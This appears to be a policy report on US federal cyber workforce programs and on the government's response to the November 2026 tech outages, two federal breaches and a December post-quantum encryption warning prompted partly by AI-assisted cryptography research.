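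Divestment seems worth requiring, despite its drawbacks, for the few officials who decide which models are dangerous and who gets early access. A complete ban on hiring former AI company employees would have excluded Burns even if he had no remaining stake in either company, and the evidence that such employees favor their old firms in these jobs is too weak to justify excluding all of them.

### How much anyone knows about what works

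CyberCorps has the best evidence that its graduates are good employees. In surveys for its latest evaluation, 72% of supervisors said its graduates were better employees than others in similar jobs. The surveys recorded supervisors' opinions, not measured performance, and the evaluators are part of OPM, which helps run the program.

Among the surveyed graduates who had finished their required service one to eight years earlier, just under half had left their first position within three years. Some had moved to a different job with the same employer, so this is not the share who left government.

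The only data on the Tech Force so far is a headcount, and its first two-year terms will not end until 2028. The DHS pay system has been running longer, but audits of it mainly show that it hired too few people. No study appears to compare these programs on the same kind of work, or to test whether seconded experts evaluate AI models better than permanent ones.

Hiring times are hard to compare even within DHS. GAO found that the department had not standardized how its agencies report them, and DHS began changing its rules only in 2024. OPM launched a dashboard of the government-wide cyber workforce in 2023, but in March, in *Cyber Workforce* (2026), GAO was still urging OPM to use evidence to decide the dashboard's future. According to GAO, the Commerce Department, which has to staff CAISI, told auditors that it would complete an initial analysis of its workforce needs, with all related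 work due by December 20, 2026.

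## The outages of November 2026 as a test of the response

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, a run of computer failures disrupted email, air travel, banking and a classified intelligence network. Many of CISA's recruits were still waiting to start work. Officials found no coordinated attack, but many Americans suspected one. The administration had to explain the failures, though most happened on systems it did not run. Two weeks later, it issued a warning about encryption but kept part of the reason secret.

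### What failed, and when

The dates and stated causes below come mainly from Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 12–14 | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and Copilot, for about 36 hours | An old software defect that a shift in traffic exposed |
| Nov. 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications | A router installation |
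| Nov. 13–14 | Workday | Personnel software | A test of a backup site that connected to live data |
| Nov. 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Transactions, with effects at other banks | A software bug |
| Nov. 16 | United Airlines | Tools that pilots use | No detailed cause |
| Nov. 17 | NSA | Classified internal network | Security patches, according to Jay Clayton |
| Nov. 17 | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | An internal update |
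| Nov. 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins | An unspecified technical problem |

IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* also lists hacking incidents that week at Expedia, Vanderbilt University and a community hospital. In another, an attacker used a tool called Optimizely to insert malicious code into the websites of 178 organizations. Authorities have not tied any of these incidents to the outages.

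The FAA failure is the best documented. The agency halted departures nationwide on the afternoon of November 13 and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Airlines canceled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, told a House subcommittee on December 1 that the trouble began on October 21, when the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. On November 13 a technician who was unaware of a fault in the main fiber-optic line forced the installation through and set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line (Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026)). Older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five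 seconds. The failure affected 17 of the country's 22 regional control centers, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

The parties still disagree about fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on December 2 that the contractor had misconfigured the router, according to WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. He also said L3Harris had not handed over network logs, while the company says FAA officials could see them from November 14. If Duffy is right, the FAA could not get logs from a network it depends on but does not own. If L3Harris is right, the agency had the logs and still could not explain the failure four days later, which suggests it had too few people who could interpret them. Duffy has asked for an independent investigation of the contractor and an audit of the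 FAA's oversight.

### How far patching explains the outages

Several experts soon thought the outages were probably linked to companies' hurried efforts to fix flaws that AI had helped find, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said patches were sometimes causing short-term disruption. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times went further and described the outages as driven by such patches.

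Hurried patching is a well-supported explanation for one of the eight failures in the table and a reasonable suspicion for a few others. Officials have tied only the NSA's failure to a security patch. The FAA was installing hardware, Workday was running a safety exercise, and the defect behind Microsoft's outage was months old. Apple and JPMorgan have not disclosed whether their problems involved a security fix. It is speculation, but patching could also have contributed indirectly, for instance if some of Microsoft's servers were out of service for updates when the traffic shifted.

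Some people thought the outages had to have a common cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) and suspected a shared vendor, update or other dependency. He gave no figure for how many such failures happen in an ordinary week, so his claim is hard to judge. After the ground stop, reporters also had more reason to cover failures they would normally ignore, such as sign-in trouble at a hotel chain. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent was very unlikely but could not rule it out.

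Rubio called the incidents completely unrelated, which fits the evidence if he meant that none of them caused another. But if many organizations were rushing to install patches, they were under the same pressure, as his remark about patches implied.

### How an emergency patch breaks other systems

The patch that brought down the NSA's network was for PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. In August, researchers at the security company Calif found the two php2shell flaws in PHP with the help of an AI model. PHP's developers rushed out a fix on October 21 after the details leaked. That day, the FBI, NSA and CISA told organizations to patch immediately or take affected systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

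An organization would normally install such a patch on a copy of its system first and check the programs that depend on the patched software. It would then patch a few working machines, watch them, and continue if they ran properly. In an emergency it may rush these steps or skip some, and several things can go wrong:

- The patch changes how the software behaves, and an older program that relied on the old behavior stops working.
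- The server has to restart. If it has run for months, it may fail to start because of an unrelated fault that nobody had noticed.
- Other machines keep trying to reach the server while it is down, and their requests overload the servers that still work.
- Staff patch the main system and its backup together, so both fail.

Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches often change the components "that everything else depends on". Clayton said that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up" in the NSA outage, which resembles the restart problem. The agency also staggered its employees' arrival times because it feared the network could not handle everyone signing in at once.

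More patches mean more chances of failure, even if each patch is as reliable as before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each fix independently had a one-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of causing a serious outage at a particular company, the chance of at least one outage would be about 6% with 60 fixes (1 − 0.999^60) and about 70% with 1,200. The real increase in risk is probably smaller, because no company runs all of Microsoft's products and one update can contain many fixes.

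The NSA's outage is an imperfect example of a rushed patch. It came 27 days after the October warning, and the agency said it happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". Clayton's account and the agency's could both be true if staff installed an urgent patch during planned maintenance, but neither shows how thoroughly they had tested it. The network is also cut off from the public internet, which protects it from most hackers looking for PHP flaws. A slower installation might have been safer there, though it would have given an intruder already inside more time.

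The threat may have been smaller than people feared in October. About three weeks after the fix, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The warning may be part of the reason, since many organizations patched or went offline.

A lack of expertise probably did not cause the outage at the NSA, which has some of the government's best technical staff. A US intelligence official told CBS News that the volume and speed of changes can overwhelm aging equipment. The five components of capacity do not include modern equipment, but a lack of it limits what even expert staff can do.

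Reports also differ on how long the outage lasted. CBS News' sources said the network was working again by November 18, while CNews' *Сеть АНБ вывело из строя обновление PHP* (2026) cites an NBC report that it was still down after three days.

### What the government did and said

The Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, were calling lenders within minutes of learning about JPMorgan's outage, according to one of Reuters' anonymous sources. They wanted to know whether the bank had contained the problem and whether it was an attack, and they asked banks to reassure customers. The OCC already had the legal authority over banks and the regular contact with them that it needed. Its head, Jonathan Gould, called the outage "an isolated incident" the next day. This was somewhat early, because the OCC still planned to verify what it had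 heard.

Officials' public explanations were less orderly. On the night of the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters there had been no cyberattack, then added, "There's nothing completely certain right now." *Cascade of outages triggers conspiracy theories—and finger-pointing*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, reports that he flew to a college football game the next day and angered some White House officials. Vice President JD Vance said on Fox News on Monday night that people did not need to build bunkers, and President Trump said on Tuesday that the outages were "fine".

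By Tuesday, five days after Microsoft's outage, the president's advisers had decided to push back harder against theories of a coordinated attack. TikTok videos with the hashtag "cyberattack" had drawn more than 14 million views in a week. Clayton said on television that officials saw no signs of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, and Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of malicious actors. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) repeated their message in writing on Wednesday.

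Clayton was more careful than most of his colleagues. He told the House Homeland Security Committee that day that the public was right to ask questions, and that "based on what we know today" these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes (The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026)). On television, however, he mistakenly said the PHP update was about ten days old, when it was nearly four weeks old. At the House hearing, Mullin called the ground stop "a success" because thousands of planes had landed safely, which is a fair defense of the air traffic controllers but does not explain why the network failed.

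Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected that no one can rule out an attack without knowing what caused the failure. Investigators can sometimes rule one out before they know the cause, for example by tracing the trouble to a machine that a known technician had just installed. But on the day that Duffy said he lacked clarity about the root cause, officials could safely say only that they had seen no sign so far of an attack on the FAA.

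### The attacks on the FBI and the Agriculture Department

Two federal agencies suffered reported break-ins while the administration was reassuring the public. CNN's *The FBI was hacked again* (2026) cites two people briefed on an investigation into an apparent breach of the National Crime Information Center, a database that police nationwide use for warrants and background checks. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) cites sources who dated the attack to Thursday, November 19. That day, after bureau officials had learned of the attack, FBI Director Kash Patel went on Fox News to promote the bureau's cybersecurity work and said, "We are staying ahead of the curve." Trump confirmed over the weekend that he had been briefed and said, "It's not good." The FBI did not comment on the breach.

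Also on November 19, the Agriculture Department told employees that hackers had breached a system that pays farmers. CISA referred reporters' questions to the department, which did not immediately respond, according to Khaleej Times' *Hackers breached US Department of Agriculture, NBC News reports* (2026). Undersecretary Richard Fordyce said the next day that the department had lost no data because its protections had worked. IBTimes UK's *US Agriculture Department Hack Raises Fears Over Food Safety Data* cites other reports that officials had not yet established whether the hackers took anything. The department reset its database passwords. The disruption delayed loans and payments to farmers.

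It is too early to judge which component of capacity failed in either case, because neither agency has explained how the hackers got in or who they were. There is also no public evidence that they used AI. For the Agriculture Department, one clue is a GAO report, published the same day, that found gaps in how the food sector shares real-time threat information with CISA. Those gaps are a problem of access, but the report covers the whole sector and does not establish that better sharing would have stopped this attack.

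These attacks do not contradict Clayton, who was talking about the outages. But people who had just heard officials deny a cyberattack and then learned of two from anonymous sources had some reason to trust the officials less.

### The charge that no one spoke for the government

Democrats said the administration had been slow to explain the outages and at times too deferential to technology companies. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the president's own side. Brian Harrell, an assistant secretary at Homeland Security in Trump's first term, called the administration's answers "bumbling". Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, asked for transparency, though she praised the White House after Clayton appeared on television. A former senior cyber official told Sabin that the country had no consistent voice on cybersecurity in a crisis. A CISA official worried that the administration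 would in some ways "cede the narrative back to the companies".

White House spokesperson Liz Huston replied that the president had made cybersecurity "a top national security priority", citing the Super Intelligence Force and the nomination of Kirsten Davies, and said the approach involved the whole government. Her reply covered policy and appointments but did not address the complaint about the first five days. The advisers' own account of changing course on Tuesday supports that complaint.

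The administration could not explain Microsoft's or Apple's failure before the companies did, and a confident early statement could have been wrong. But it could have chosen one official to give regular updates on what investigators knew and did not know. Instead, Duffy, Mullin, Vance, Rubio and Clayton all spoke. The Wall Street Journal's account of the response mentions neither Sean Cairncross, who was still the national cyber director, nor CISA.

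Part of the problem was that no office clearly had the job of explaining several accidental failures at once. The director's office prepares the government's response to major cyberattacks, but officials said there had been no attack. Transportation was responsible for the flights, Treasury and the OCC for the banks, and the NSA for its own network. The administration replaced Cairncross on November 19, but changing the director does not settle which office should explain such failures.

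### The December warning about encryption

Most encryption on the internet relies on older methods, such as RSA, that a large enough quantum computer could break. No such computer exists yet, but spies can collect encrypted data now and read it later. In August 2024, NIST therefore published three post-quantum cryptography standards based on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

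On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published research in which an unreleased Claude model found a new way to approach some of the mathematics behind lattice cryptography. The company said that the method posed no practical threat, but that the company was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, one of the experts who assessed the work, said it contained no improved attack on the two standards and made some simpler "unstructured" lattice designs look more secure (The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*).

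Two days later the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to list where they use vulnerable encryption, plan to replace hardware they cannot update, and make sure new systems can switch algorithms later, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. In a separate statement that day, the NSA, CISA and ONCD said that recent advances in AI posed no immediate and widespread threat to the encryption in use.

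The NSA's warning was broader than a reaction to Anthropic's paper, although the timing suggested a link. The agency referred to "discoveries" by several unnamed AI companies that affect the encryption businesses and agencies use now. Anthropic's paper is about the newer standards, and its attack requires a quantum computer. The Record reported in December that Britain's NCSC had said the published work and the undisclosed discoveries were separate. The NSA also still recommends lattice-based standards, which suggests that it was not acting on a fear that lattices were failing.

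The public does not know what the discoveries are. Nic Carter, an investor quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), thought either that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the math problems behind today's encryption, or that the NSA might be broadly worried about lattices. The first guess fits the NSA's wording better, but there is no public evidence for it. A more routine reason for the timing is that new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027.

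NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards and asked organizations to move faster, starting with their most sensitive systems (Fakti, *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*, 2026). Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, also wanted organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but in a measured way. Under the NCSC's existing timetable, large organizations should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

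### Whether the message was clearer this time

In December the government gave much better practical instructions than in November. Three agencies issued one statement, the NSA told a defined audience what to do, NIST backed the same course a day later, and large technology companies supported it. ONCD, hardly visible during the outages, had its name on the joint statement. Some of the improvement may be due to Clayton, who was acting director by then. But the comparison overstates the improvement, because the agencies could prepare the December announcement in advance, whereas the outages surprised them.

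Federal statements were less clear about why replacing encryption was urgent. The NSA wanted immediate action, while the joint statement said there was no immediate and widespread threat. These positions are consistent, because the replacement takes years and has to start before the danger is general, but a hurried reader could easily miss this. The National Law Review's *6 Steps Businesses Can Take to Heed Recent Federal Warning* (2026) told businesses that AI could now "circumvent existing quantum cryptography", which neither Anthropic nor the government had said. News reports also disagreed about whether federal agencies have to finish the replacement by 2030 or 2035.

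Officials had a better reason to be vague than they did in November. Describing a weakness in today's encryption could help attackers exploit it before anyone had replaced the encryption, while describing a faulty router would have put few people at risk. The government also seems to have had the access and expertise it needed, since the companies reported their discoveries to it and NIST assessed the new research within days. But it is asking utilities and small businesses to spend money on a danger it will not describe, so they will have to trust it. They will also need help replacing their encryption, much of it from CISA's depleted regional staff.
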